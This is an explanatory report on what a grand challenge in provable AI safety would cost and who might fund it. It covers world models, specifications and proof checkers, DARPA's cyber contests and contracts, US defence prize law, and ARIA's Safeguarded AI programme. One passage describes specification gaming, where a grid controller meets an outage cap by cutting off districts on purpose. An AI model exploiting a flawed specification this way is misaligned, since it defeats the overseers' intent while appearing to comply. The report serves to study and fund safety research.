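# Who would fund a grand challenge in provable AI safety, and what it would cost

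## What a guaranteed-safe AI challenge would pay for, and how its money is counted

A grand challenge is a public competition or coordinated effort with a stated goal, rules for judging success and money tied to results. Guaranteed-safe AI is AI with a quantitative safety guarantee that can be checked, given a model of the world and a specification of what the system must or must not do. A grand challenge in guaranteed-safe AI would pay teams to build such a system and prove its guarantee in public.

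Several sponsors have already funded related work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and repair software flaws automatically. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs Safeguarded AI, a research programme on mathematical guarantees. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize offers money for AI models that solve olympiad problems. How useful these budgets are for estimating the cost of a new challenge depends on what a winning team would have to build.

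### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the standard definition of a guaranteed-safe AI system. Such a system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

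A controller for an electricity grid makes this concrete. Suppose a company trains a neural network to decide, minute by minute, which power stations and batteries feed the grid. Grid balancing was one of the demonstrations that Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's original plan for its programme, had in view. The world model would cover demand, weather, generators, power lines and the way faults spread between them. The specification would define a blackout and cap its probability. Dalrymple's sample specification sets the cap at one in ten thousand and counts only harm that would not have occurred had the AI done nothing. Carried over to one year on the grid, it reads:

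P(blackout with the controller acting, and none had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

The verifier must establish this for every starting condition that the world model allows.

Such a claim would be hard to support by testing alone. By the usual rule of thumb, a tester would need about 30,000 years without a blackout to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of one is below one in ten thousand. A fast simulator could run those years, but the result would hold only for the mix of conditions the tester fed into it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a million safe miles by self-driving cars are little evidence that the next million will be safe if human drivers start behaving differently around the cars.

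The weak point of a proof is its world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the controller meets its specification for n steps inside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the controller should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps over a year, n is 8,760. If the model is very good, with ε at one in a million, the formula gives about 0.991. The chance of failure could therefore be almost 0.9 per cent, about 87 times the 0.01 per cent bound that the proof established. The modelling error would shrink to the size of that bound only if ε were about one in 88 million. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why a sponsor who paid only for proofs would be buying the smaller part of the assurance.

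One objection is that the world is too complicated for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. They also suggest that modellers can list a set of possible behaviours for grid operators, rather than predict what each one will do, and require the proof to hold for all of them. They add that engineers can monitor the running system for signs that the model has failed, and hand control to a simpler backup.

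The specification can also be wrong, and its errors are harder to notice. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a program that lists the elements two arrays have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. A grid specification that counted only unplanned outages would have the same flaw, since a controller could meet it by cutting off whole districts on purpose. Lahiri argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is right. A challenge would therefore need to pay for experts' time to check the specification before the contest opens and again when odd entries come in.

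Organisers would also have to decide how strong a guarantee must be to win. The 2024 definition accepts a full proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly covers systems that meet their specification with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. A prize for full proofs would attract quite different entries from a prize for converging estimates.

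### Why checking a proof costs less than finding it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input, not just the ones tested. ARIA (2026), in its *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation*, describes the benefit as removing whole classes of exploitable errors instead of patching them one at a time. When a proof is machine-checked, a small trusted program verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

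For the grid controller, the certificate could be a function B that gives every state of the grid a risk score. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B is never negative, and is at least 1 in every blackout state.
- B is at most 1/10,000 in every permitted starting state.
- From any state, once the controller has acted, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its value now.

A score that starts at one ten-thousandth and never rises on average has at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever reaching 1. The blackout bound follows from this standard inequality about random processes, and it covers all blackouts, including those the controller causes. Several certificate types on Dalrymple's 2024 list, including barrier certificates, use this principle.

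Finding B may take an enormous search, and researchers now train neural networks to propose candidates. Checking B only requires confirming three conditions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann bases ARIA's tooling plans on this difference, with AI doing the search and a small checker verifying the result. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is the easy part, and say a basic proof checker takes a few hundred lines of code.

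Checking B is only relatively easy, because the third condition involves the controller's neural network. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which reports on a yearly contest between verification tools, proving properties of neural networks remains an open problem. A sensible rule would therefore require entrants to submit a detailed proof of each condition along with B, so that the judges only have to check the proofs mechanically.

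The cost of the search is changing quickly. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues called the burden of strong guarantees very high even for fairly simple software, because the work needed rare specialists. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports that practitioners still routinely abandon production-scale proofs when they expect them to take too long. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to bring the cost down, and *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that machine verification pays for itself at AI speed. These claims are about software and its supporting hardware. A proof for a power grid must also account for weather, physics and a learned controller, and Ammann concedes that a conventional proof of stability for such a system may be out of reach. A grid budget based on the savings from software proofs would probably be too low.

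### Paying in advance and paying on results

A sponsor can pay for research in advance, through grants and contracts, or afterwards, through prizes. Oscar Delaney (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, calls these push and pull funding. With a grant, the sponsor picks the team and bears the loss if the work fails, whereas teams competing for a prize bear that loss themselves.

Delaney thinks prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily verify a solution and when publicity adds to the reward. He cites mathematical proofs as far easier to verify than to produce, so the grid certificate fits well. He also warns that teams will exploit a badly written winning condition. The empty-list specification shows how easily experts can write one. Rivals keep early results to themselves and repeat each other's work, and capable groups without savings may never enter. He proposes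 paying some money up front and offering intermediate prizes on condition that winners share their findings.

Formal verification already has a small working example of payment on results, the Rust Foundation's open contest to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), each challenge states a target, assumptions, explicit success criteria and a cash reward on completion, and a technical committee reviews the entries. By March 2026 the organisers had published 29 challenges and received more than 450 code submissions. At least 21 outside contributors from four institutions had taken part, which is few for an open contest.

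Entrants to the Rust challenge could start writing proofs at once because the code already existed. A grid challenge could not start until somebody had built the world model and agreed the specification. A funder would do better to pay for that work in advance than to offer a prize for it, since each team would build its own version and the judges could not compare the results.

A sponsor can pay in advance in stages. Dalrymple's 2024 plan started application teams on small "Phase 0" sums to learn what customers needed, find data and design evaluations. For the programme's core software, one or two firms would first work out the requirements, and a much larger award would follow if that went well. The sponsor still carries the risk, but can stop after the first stage, when it has spent little.

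### Counting the money

Research funding announcements often combine different kinds of figures, which this hypothetical case separates. A sponsor announces $30 million for the grid challenge: $10 million for winners, $8 million in contracts for four teams, and $12 million for simulators, judging, staff and an independent red team that tries to break the entries. An AI company adds model credits with a list price of $4 million. The contest closes without anyone proving the bound.

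| Term | Meaning | In the invented challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Money announced | $30 million |
| Award | Money assigned to a named recipient | $8 million, in contracts |
| Payout | Money handed over | $5 million, if the sponsor ended the contracts early |
| Prize purse | Money set aside for winners, whether or not anyone wins it | $10 million, all unclaimed |
| Programme cost | Everything the sponsor spends, including organisers, test systems, judging, team funding and prizes | $17 million |
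| In-kind contribution | Support given as credits, computing or staff time | $4 million at list price |

The figure in a headline such as "$34 million for safe AI" would be double what the sponsor spent and nearly seven times what the teams received in cash. Quoting only the prize money would understate the spending, because it leaves out the cost of the simulators and judges. The cash total excludes in-kind support because credits may cost the donor much less than their list price, and a team cannot pay salaries with them.

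The £59 million in the title of ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards we need for transformational AI* was worth roughly $75 million in early 2024, at about $1.27 to the pound. The commitment is in pounds, so the dollar figure is an estimate that changes with the exchange rate. The money funds a whole research programme rather than a prize.

### Proposals so far

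No sponsor appears to have publicly announced, costed or funded a grand challenge in guaranteed-safe AI by early December 2026. The phrase "grand challenge" is common in the field, but often has no money attached. The computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a Verified Software Grand Challenge in 2003 as a long effort by the research community. Lahiri uses the phrase in the paper's subtitle and asks for sustained investment, but does not offer prize money. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) came closer in subject with *Provably safe systems*, which ends its case for provable safety with a list of challenge problems and an invitation to readers.

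The nearest official proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would direct the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, to run prize competitions with published targets and success metrics. Eligible topics include energy as well as safety and robustness, so the grid controller could qualify under both, although the bill does not mention guaranteed-safe AI by name. Each winner would receive at least $1 million in cash, or at least $10 million in the cancer competition the bill requires, and existing rules would allow prizes above $50 million. Companies would have to be incorporated and mainly based in the United States, and individuals would have to be citizens or permanent residents, which excludes most foreign teams.

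The bill appropriates nothing, so by the rules above it commits no money. It would let the NSF accept funds from companies, nonprofits and other agencies, and a philanthropist could in principle pay for a guaranteed-safe AI contest this way. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Cory Booker's office, lists three senators and two representatives from both parties as backers. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), and the Senate's both date from 9 February 2026. As of June, the page on the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) at FYI, a science policy tracker, showed no further action in the Senate.

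Some essays discuss much larger sums. Delaney raises the idea of a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", paid when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees that someone has done it. He names no sponsor and doubts that one big prize at the end is the best design. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also discusses what billions in prizes might achieve, and notes that earlier prize schemes either stayed below $200 million or served large industries that already existed. That precedent weighs against a prize of billions for guaranteed-safe AI, because no industry sells it yet.

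Funders have committed money to related goals. Yang Liang (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, a Chinese news report, describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the philanthropic organisation SFC for getting AI companies to help inspect each other's safety before deployment. The investor Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. Reaching the upper figure depends on other donors. For every two dollars they give, Tallinn will add one, up to a further $5 million. The prize rewards inspections and does not require proof.

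*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a much smaller contest that is closer to the mathematics. It promises a pool of at least $100,000 for algorithms that take a neural network's weights and estimate its average output over random inputs. The networks have random weights and perform no task, and the winning algorithm will produce an estimate, which falls well short of a certificate for a grid.

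Other, unpublished plans may exist. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2026) told supporters in February that his organisation was showing funders a "semi-private draft proposal + budget" for building new organisations to work on neglected bottlenecks in AI resilience. The proposal's starting points include about twenty cybersecurity challenges. Atlas has not published the budget figure, and the plan as described is to build organisations rather than offer a prize.

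## DARPA: staged prizes and research contracts

DARPA has funded software assurance both by awarding prizes for results and by paying for research in advance. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, offered $29.5 million in prizes. DARPA has also signed research contracts for work closer to guaranteed-safe AI, including formally verified software for military vehicles and, more recently, mathematical guarantees on the performance of AI models. The challenge is an example of prize money spread over two years, and the contracts give some idea of what DARPA pays for proofs.

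### Where the $29.5 million went

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 at DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference. Each entrant had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds flaws in source code and writes the repairs without human help. More than 90 teams signed up, according to The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition*, and 39 remained by the semifinal in August 2024.

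The top seven teams in the semifinal each won $2 million and advanced to a final a year later (DARPA, 2024). For the final, DARPA offered prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (DARPA, 2025). The prizes for both stages total $22.5 million, leaving $7 million of the advertised purse. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, reports that $7 million was reserved for small businesses. DARPA reportedly paid this as seven awards of $1 million, but it did not confirm that split in its announcements of the semifinal and final.

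| Stage | Recipients | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business awards | Reportedly seven, at $1 million each | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | Seven teams, at $2 million each | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | Three teams, at $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Advertised purse | | $29.5 million |
| Added at the final, for use in real infrastructure | Open to the competing teams | $1.4 million |

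Only 29 per cent of the advertised prize money depended on the final. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, came first and won $6 million over the two rounds. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $5 million, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, won $3.5 million. The other four finalists each kept the $2 million they had won in the semifinal. These sums exclude any small-business awards.

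By paying so much at the semifinal, DARPA took on part of the risk that a single grand prize leaves with the teams. One finalist, Lacrosse, scored 9.59 points in the final compared with Team Atlanta's 392.76, according to the programme manager's scoreboard (Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*), but DARPA had already awarded Lacrosse the same $2 million as the other finalists.

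In return for the money and a place in the final, each team had to agree to release its system afterwards as open-source software. Four of the seven did so on the day of the results, and the organisers scheduled the other three for release within about two weeks. A similar clause in a guaranteed-safe AI contest would give the public the losing teams' proof tools as well as the winner's. It would only partly address Delaney's complaint about secrecy between rivals, because the AI Cyber Challenge required publication only after the final.

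The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder of medical research, joined the contest in March 2024. Its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* lists a commitment of $20 million for prizes and for moving the teams' technology into real use, but does not give the split. Part of that money probably went into the advertised purse of $29.5 million, so adding the two figures would probably count some money twice. If all of it went into the purse, DARPA would have needed to provide only $9.5 million for prizes itself.

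On the day of the results, the two agencies added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that build their systems into software used in critical infrastructure, such as hospital systems. That brought the total prize money on offer to $30.9 million, excluding the model credits that AI companies gave the finalists. ARPA-H reports that the three winners received their final prizes, which totaled $8.5 million. The announcements show that the agencies committed the extra $1.4 million, but not that they paid it.

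### What the final measured

The organisers took well-known open-source projects and planted realistic flaws in them, so they had an answer key before the contest began. Some challenges gave the systems a whole code base to search, while others gave them a base version and a recent change. A system could score with four kinds of submission:

- an input that triggers the flaw and so proves that it exists
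- a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the software working
- a verdict on whether a supplied bug report is correct
- a bundle that links the submissions belonging to one flaw

DARPA gave a patch three times the weight of a discovery, and some scores fell over time. Three unscored practice rounds came before the scored one. After each round, the organisers gave each team the data from its own system to help the team improve it.

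DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 of the 63 (68 per cent). At the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems had found 22 of 59 and patched 15. Both shares more than doubled, but the comparison is rough because the semifinal used five software projects and the final used 28. The totals also combine every team's work, so they overstate what a buyer could expect from any one system.

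Carney's slides from the prize ceremony give lower percentages for the final, 77 per cent found and 61 per cent patched, because the organisers then believed they had planted 70 flaws. A later review reduced that count to 63 but did not change the numbers found and patched. One sentence in DARPA's corrected announcement still describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws the teams identified. The teams patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, which is about 80 per cent.

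The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C projects. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The teams supplied 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java projects.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Carney's slides, the $152 is the cost of one successful submission of any of the four kinds. The scored round cost $359,000 in total, including $82,000 for language models. That is roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. This figure is much higher than $152 because seven teams worked on the same flaws and could make several submissions about each. Neither figure includes the labour of the engineers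 who spent up to two years building the systems, whereas a bug bounty has to cover the finder's labour.

Computing for the scored round cost about 1.2 per cent of the advertised prize money. A sponsor planning a similar contest should worry much less about the cost of running the entries than about the cost of preparing the challenges and supporting the teams.

The final has a serious gap as a model for judging guaranteed-safe AI. Nine planted flaws went undetected by all seven systems, and the organisers know this only because they had planted them. They have no list of the real flaws, so the 18 that the systems discovered don't show how many remain in the 54 million lines of code analysed. Discovering more could not establish a bound like the one on blackouts in the grid example.

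DARPA's organisers also had an advantage that a grid contest would lack: like the Rust Foundation's contest, theirs started from code that already existed.

### The purse and the full cost

DARPA's best record of programme cost is for an older contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computers competed to find and repair software flaws without human control. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Portal Info* (2014) includes a June 2014 announcement of the first group of teams and sets out about two years of qualifying events before a final at DEF CON in 2016. DARPA held the final that year, slightly more than two years after the announcement.

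DARPA's budget books list the contest's funding by year. The table combines figures from DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (February 2015) and *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). The years are US fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year. The figures for 2014 and 2016 were reported after those years ended, but those for 2015 and 2017 are plans, so the totals are estimates. They exclude any spending before October 2013.

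| Programme, in $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge (contest) | 10.4 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 6.6 | 60.4 |
| High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (contracts) | 23.9 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 13.0 | 81.3 |
| Vetting Commodity Computing Systems (contracts) | 18.0 | 21.8 | 22.6 | 13.5 | 75.9 |
| Crowd Sourced Formal Verification (contracts) | 11.7 | 8.9 | – | – | 20.6 |

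The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

About $24.1 million of the Cyber Grand Challenge's $60.4 million came from a second budget heading, which DARPA began using for the contest in fiscal 2015. The agency said it needed sturdier competition infrastructure because so many competitors had entered. The large field therefore raised DARPA's costs even though the number of prizes stayed the same. Some of the remaining money paid for developing the competing systems and, presumably, for the prizes.

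The budget entries do not list the prizes separately. According to press accounts from the time, the final's prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, and each of the seven finalists also received $750,000 for qualifying. On those figures, the prizes totalled $9 million, or about 15 per cent of what DARPA spent or planned to spend on the programme. The $3.75 million awarded at the final was about 6 per cent. Both percentages are estimates because they combine press figures with budget plans.

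The figures found are not enough to calculate this ratio for the AI Cyber Challenge. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a commercial summary of the defence budget, describes AI-driven discovery and repair of vulnerabilities as one project within a much larger DARPA budget line. That line totalled $365.0 million in fiscal 2023, $317.9 million in 2024 and $364.8 million in 2025, but the summary gives no separate figure for the contest. DARPA's own budget books for those years may give one, as the older ones did for the Cyber Grand Challenge.

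Applying the older contest's ratio of total cost to prize money would be risky. If total cost had risen in proportion to prize money, the AI Cyber Challenge would have cost nearly $200 million. If non-prize costs had stayed at about $51 million, the total would have been about $81 million, before adjusting for inflation. The second assumption is more plausible, because a test system costs the same to build whether the winner gets $2 million or $4 million. Both totals are estimates extrapolated from the older contest's costs.

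Publicity accounts for some of the extra cost. For the Cyber Grand Challenge, developers built visualisation software so that spectators could follow a contest between machines. At the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, DARPA's exhibition at DEF CON drew more than 12,500 visits. A sponsor that wanted only the research could save this money but would lose the publicity, which is one of the benefits of holding a contest.

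The sponsor of a guaranteed-safe AI challenge should also expect to spend several million dollars before any team can compete, partly on a grid simulator. DARPA needed a similar tool for its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a three-year contest for radios that share the airwaves without a fixed plan. In fiscal 2016, it spent $5 million on writing the rules, announcing the contest, finding a host and starting work on what it called the world's largest wireless emulator. It planned to spend $14.75 million the next year and asked for $18 million for the year after. The first qualifying event took place in the second year.

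The radio contest also combined the two methods of payment. On one track DARPA selected teams based on written proposals, and on the other anyone could enter through a qualifying event. This lets a sponsor secure a few capable entrants while keeping the contest open to unknown ones.

### What DARPA buys by contract

DARPA spent more on High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), its main formal verification programme of the 2010s, than on the Cyber Grand Challenge. HACMS aimed to protect the small computers inside vehicles and weapons from hackers. These computers have little capacity to spare for security software, so the programme tried to remove security flaws in advance. Its teams worked on an operating system and on control software generated automatically from high-level specifications.

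In fiscal 2015 the teams were to prove "full functional correctness" for both, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires, and then show that particular security properties follow. For 2016 DARPA planned to apply the method to a quadcopter, a helicopter, an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car. It wanted computer-tracked arguments for at least six security properties of whole systems, followed by attacks from a red team.

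The 2017 budget book reports that DARPA's teams refitted several vehicles, including a military helicopter and a military transport vehicle, and that penetration tests showed the method was effective. The entry does not describe the attacks, how long they lasted or how much access the attackers had at the start. It is the sponsor's own account, and is good evidence that verified software could run on real military vehicles but weaker evidence of how well that software could withstand attack.

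HACMS also shows how far a budget request can differ from later spending. In February 2015 DARPA requested $34.5 million for the programme for fiscal 2016, but the later budget book puts that year's figure at $20.5 million, about 41 per cent less. The four-year total of $81.3 million leaves out part of the cost of verified software, because the 2014 work extended an existing operating system that somebody had paid for earlier.

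Of DARPA's completed programmes, HACMS is the most useful guide to the cost of a guaranteed-safe AI challenge, because it combined proofs, working vehicles and an independent attack. Its goal was narrower than the grid example's. The proofs covered whether software followed its specification and kept intruders out, but they did not bound the probability of an accident, and no learned controller appears in the budget entries.

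With Crowd Sourced Formal Verification, DARPA tried to increase the small number of people who could do such work. Developers turned verification problems into online games that members of the public could solve without training. Software then converted the players' solutions into annotations on the original code that formal verification tools could use. By the end of fiscal 2014 the programme had built five games and applied them to Java and C programs with hundreds of thousands of lines. DARPA budgeted $20.6 million for the last two years. The budget entries list no prizes for players.

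DARPA has also funded competition through research contracts instead of prizes. Its Vetting Commodity Computing Systems programme looked for hidden malicious functions in ordinary computers, phones and routers. DARPA hired some teams to build detection tools and others to produce challenge programs with malicious functions inside, then measured how the tools performed. It planned to keep the contests going and make the hidden functions harder to find. A guaranteed-safe AI challenge would need a similar contest between a blue team and a red team.

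Another contract programme, Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems, funded tools to detect cyberattacks on American power networks and speed up recovery. The work included simulation-based exercises and techniques for predicting how faults cascade across large parts of a grid. DARPA listed $17.5 million for the programme in fiscal 2016, planned $26.5 million for 2017 and requested $32.9 million for 2018, a total of $76.9 million. Only part of that was for simulation and prediction, and the programme did not try to prove anything about an AI controller. Still, the total suggests that a realistic world model of a grid could be one of the larger items in a challenge budget.

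DARPA's more recent contracts come closer to AI guarantees. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals for a programme known as AIQ, sought mathematical guarantees on the performance of generative AI. According to the call, methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can and cannot do did not yet exist. The programme has three levels:

- For a specific problem, the mathematics should predict how well a model will do on it.
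- For a class of problems, it should predict performance across a whole region of related tasks.
- For a natural class, it should predict which design of model will suit that kind of problem best.

One group of teams develops the theory and a separate group tests it on large datasets. DARPA said it would not select any organisation for both jobs, so none would test its own theory. The programme has two 18-month phases and a planned start of January 2025, so it would end in early 2028. DARPA expected to make multiple awards, but the main text of the call gives no total budget.

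For specific problems, AIQ's target is a prediction within 5 per cent of the measured result. That would help a general decide whether a model is good enough for routine planning, but it would be far too coarse for the grid controller. For a system that succeeds almost every time, a margin of 5 per cent is about 500 times the permitted one in ten thousand chance of a blackout. AIQ is also concerned with how capable a model is, not with whether its actions will stay within a safety specification.

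DARPA asks for proofs more directly in its Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) programme. It describes the usual industry approach as attaching logical reasoning tools to a large language model, which gives only weak assurance. DARPA wants to integrate machine learning and logical reasoning tightly, so that a system can learn from data and prove its conclusions. The call opened on 10 February 2026 and closed on 17 April.

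*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme manager's briefing (Grosof, 2026), sets the tests that teams must pass. In the first phase (15 months), a team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. In the second (nine months), it must combine at least two kinds of machine learning with one kind of reasoning. In both phases, the system's outputs must be fully verifiable by automatic proof, and its error rate must be no worse than that of the best existing methods. Computing time may grow only polynomially with the amount of knowledge in the system, which rules out methods that become impractically slow on large problems.

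In DARPA's CLARA program, an independent group will validate the results and write the scenarios for two hackathons, in which teams must solve problems with tools from a shared library. DARPA reportedly caps each award at $2 million for the full 24 months, about what each AI Cyber Challenge finalist won at the semifinal.

A CLARA proof would show that an answer follows from a system's rules and learned components, not that those rules describe the world correctly. CLARA will probably produce methods that a guaranteed-safe AI team could use as its verifier, but the world model and the safety specification would still need separate funding.

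In the programmes described here, DARPA used contracts rather than public prizes to fund verified operating systems, grid simulations, a theory of AI performance and AI that proves its answers. The prizes went to systems that the organisers could score on a prepared test, such as programs that patch flaws. DARPA probably chose contracts because it often had to pay researchers to work out what a good test would be. AIQ, for example, funds evaluation methods along with the theory of AI performance.

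The FANG Challenge, an older DARPA contest, partly resembles a prize for assurance. Competitors designed a military vehicle's drivetrain, and DARPA had the winning design built. A linked programme, META, developed tools to check complex designs by virtual testing, including calculations of a "probabilistic certificate of correctness". The budget book does not indicate that such a certificate decided the winner, but the two programmes are a precedent for paying for verification tools by contract and using a contest to get designs.

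### Who must approve a large defence prize

Federal law limits how freely a US defence agency can offer prizes. The main rules, in the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, allow the Secretary of Defense, acting through a short list of senior officials, to reward outstanding research, technology and prototypes. The law originally gave this power to the director of DARPA, but Congress moved it to more senior defence officials in 2006, and the director is not on the current list.

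The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must approve any competition that would award more than $2 million in cash, any single prize worth more than $20 million, and any noncash prize worth more than $20,000. If DARPA used this authority, the $10 million purse in the grid example would therefore need the under secretary's approval, while a $2 million purse would not.

Congress doubled all three thresholds in December 2025, after the AI Cyber Challenge had ended, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. DARPA's announcements do not identify the law under which it paid that contest's prizes. If it used this law, the cash limit at the time was $1 million, and both the $14 million semifinal and the $8.5 million final would have needed approval.

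From December 2014, the law barred defence competitions from awarding cash prizes above $10 million. In December 2021, Congress allowed larger prizes with the under secretary's approval, and the law now sets no absolute ceiling. A very large defence prize therefore legally requires one official's consent, but that consent doesn't provide any funds, so the practical obstacle is finding the money.

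The law lets the Department of Defense accept money for prizes from other federal agencies, state and local governments, and the private sector. A philanthropist or an AI company could therefore add to a DARPA prize. The department may not give private donors special consideration in return, which would matter if a donor company also wanted to compete.

Defence prizes must also serve a defence purpose. If a prize is for research, the law requires that the work have a potential use in military missions. A civilian grid controller might qualify, since DARPA justified its grid security programme by arguing that the armed forces depend on civilian supply systems to deploy. A contest about the safety of medical chatbots would be harder to justify.

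The law expressly allows prizes to include procurement contracts as well as cash. DARPA could offer the winner of a guaranteed-safe AI contest a modest cheque and a much larger contract to build the system for real use. This would suit companies that want a first customer more than prize money. The Defense Department would have to use an open, widely advertised competition and notify Congress within 15 days of awarding any such contract worth more than $20 million.

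Congress can also order a contest. In December 2023 it gave the Secretary of Defense 270 days to set up a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content. The order used the same prize authority and expired at the end of 2025. It named an administrator and required yearly briefings on the results, but did not set a prize amount. A similar order for guaranteed-safe AI would need an appropriation or an outside donor.

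## ARIA: contracted teams, short sprints and an independent red team

Safeguarded AI appears to be the largest public programme aimed directly at guaranteed-safe AI. ARIA has committed £59 million to it and pays teams in advance, by grant or contract. Since 2026, though, the programme has run partly like a contest, with teams working in short rounds on fixed dates and an independent red team attacking what they build in every round. ARIA adopted this design after cancelling two large parts of its first plan, one of which could have funded something like the grid controller.

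### How ARIA first divided the £59 million

Dalrymple built the original plan around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would stand between a powerful AI model and the world. A grid operator, for example, would give the gatekeeper a world model and a specification instead of querying the powerful model directly. The gatekeeper would return a controller and a proof that the controller met the specification within that world model.

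ARIA split the work into theory, tools, machine learning and applications. Theorists would define the mathematical languages, and engineers would turn them into software. ARIA (2025) explained in its call for tools teams that experts in a field such as energy would need interfaces for writing and refining world models. A smaller strand would study how groups can agree on acceptable risks. The machine-learning team would train AI to do the modelling and proving, and the applications teams would try the result in real industries.

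| Part of the programme | Sum attached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5 million in the first call | 22 projects, at least seven now closed |
| Tools, interfaces and social research | – | Continuing, with a wider remit for the tools |
| Machine learning, first phase | £1 million | Up to five teams wrote proposals |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18 million | Cancelled before any award |
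| Applications, first phase | – | Nine teams, running to their planned end |
| Applications, second phase | – | Dropped before the call opened |
| Cybersecurity, from May 2026 | £20 million | Eight projects, with more possible |

The first plan allotted a total of £22.5 million to theory and machine learning. That left about £36.5 million of the £59 million for tools, interfaces, social research, applications and any running costs that ARIA includes in that budget.

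The theory grants were small. ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million in its first call, an average of about £160,000 if that paid for all 22 projects. ARIA asked the recipients, most of them university researchers, to jointly produce one dissertation-length document defining the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications and proof certificates. One project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates, the family that includes the risk score B in the grid example. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the theory projects as closed and at least eleven as active.

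ARIA reserved its largest single award, £18 million or about 31 per cent of the programme, for one organisation to run the whole machine learning research agenda. The organisation had to be a non-profit with strong governance and security, since ARIA expected the work to produce powerful capabilities. To get good bids, ARIA (2025) first offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, who would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. That is about £200,000 per proposal if all five places were filled.

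Nine teams joined the first applications phase, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The start-up HASH, another of the nine, worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its staff interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the processes they described and identified the most promising uses for a verified AI system.

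### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA dropped the £18 million award first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, which measures AI capabilities, supported this. He expected ordinary commercial progress to soon supply many of the skills that the non-profit was meant to develop, so he thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable.

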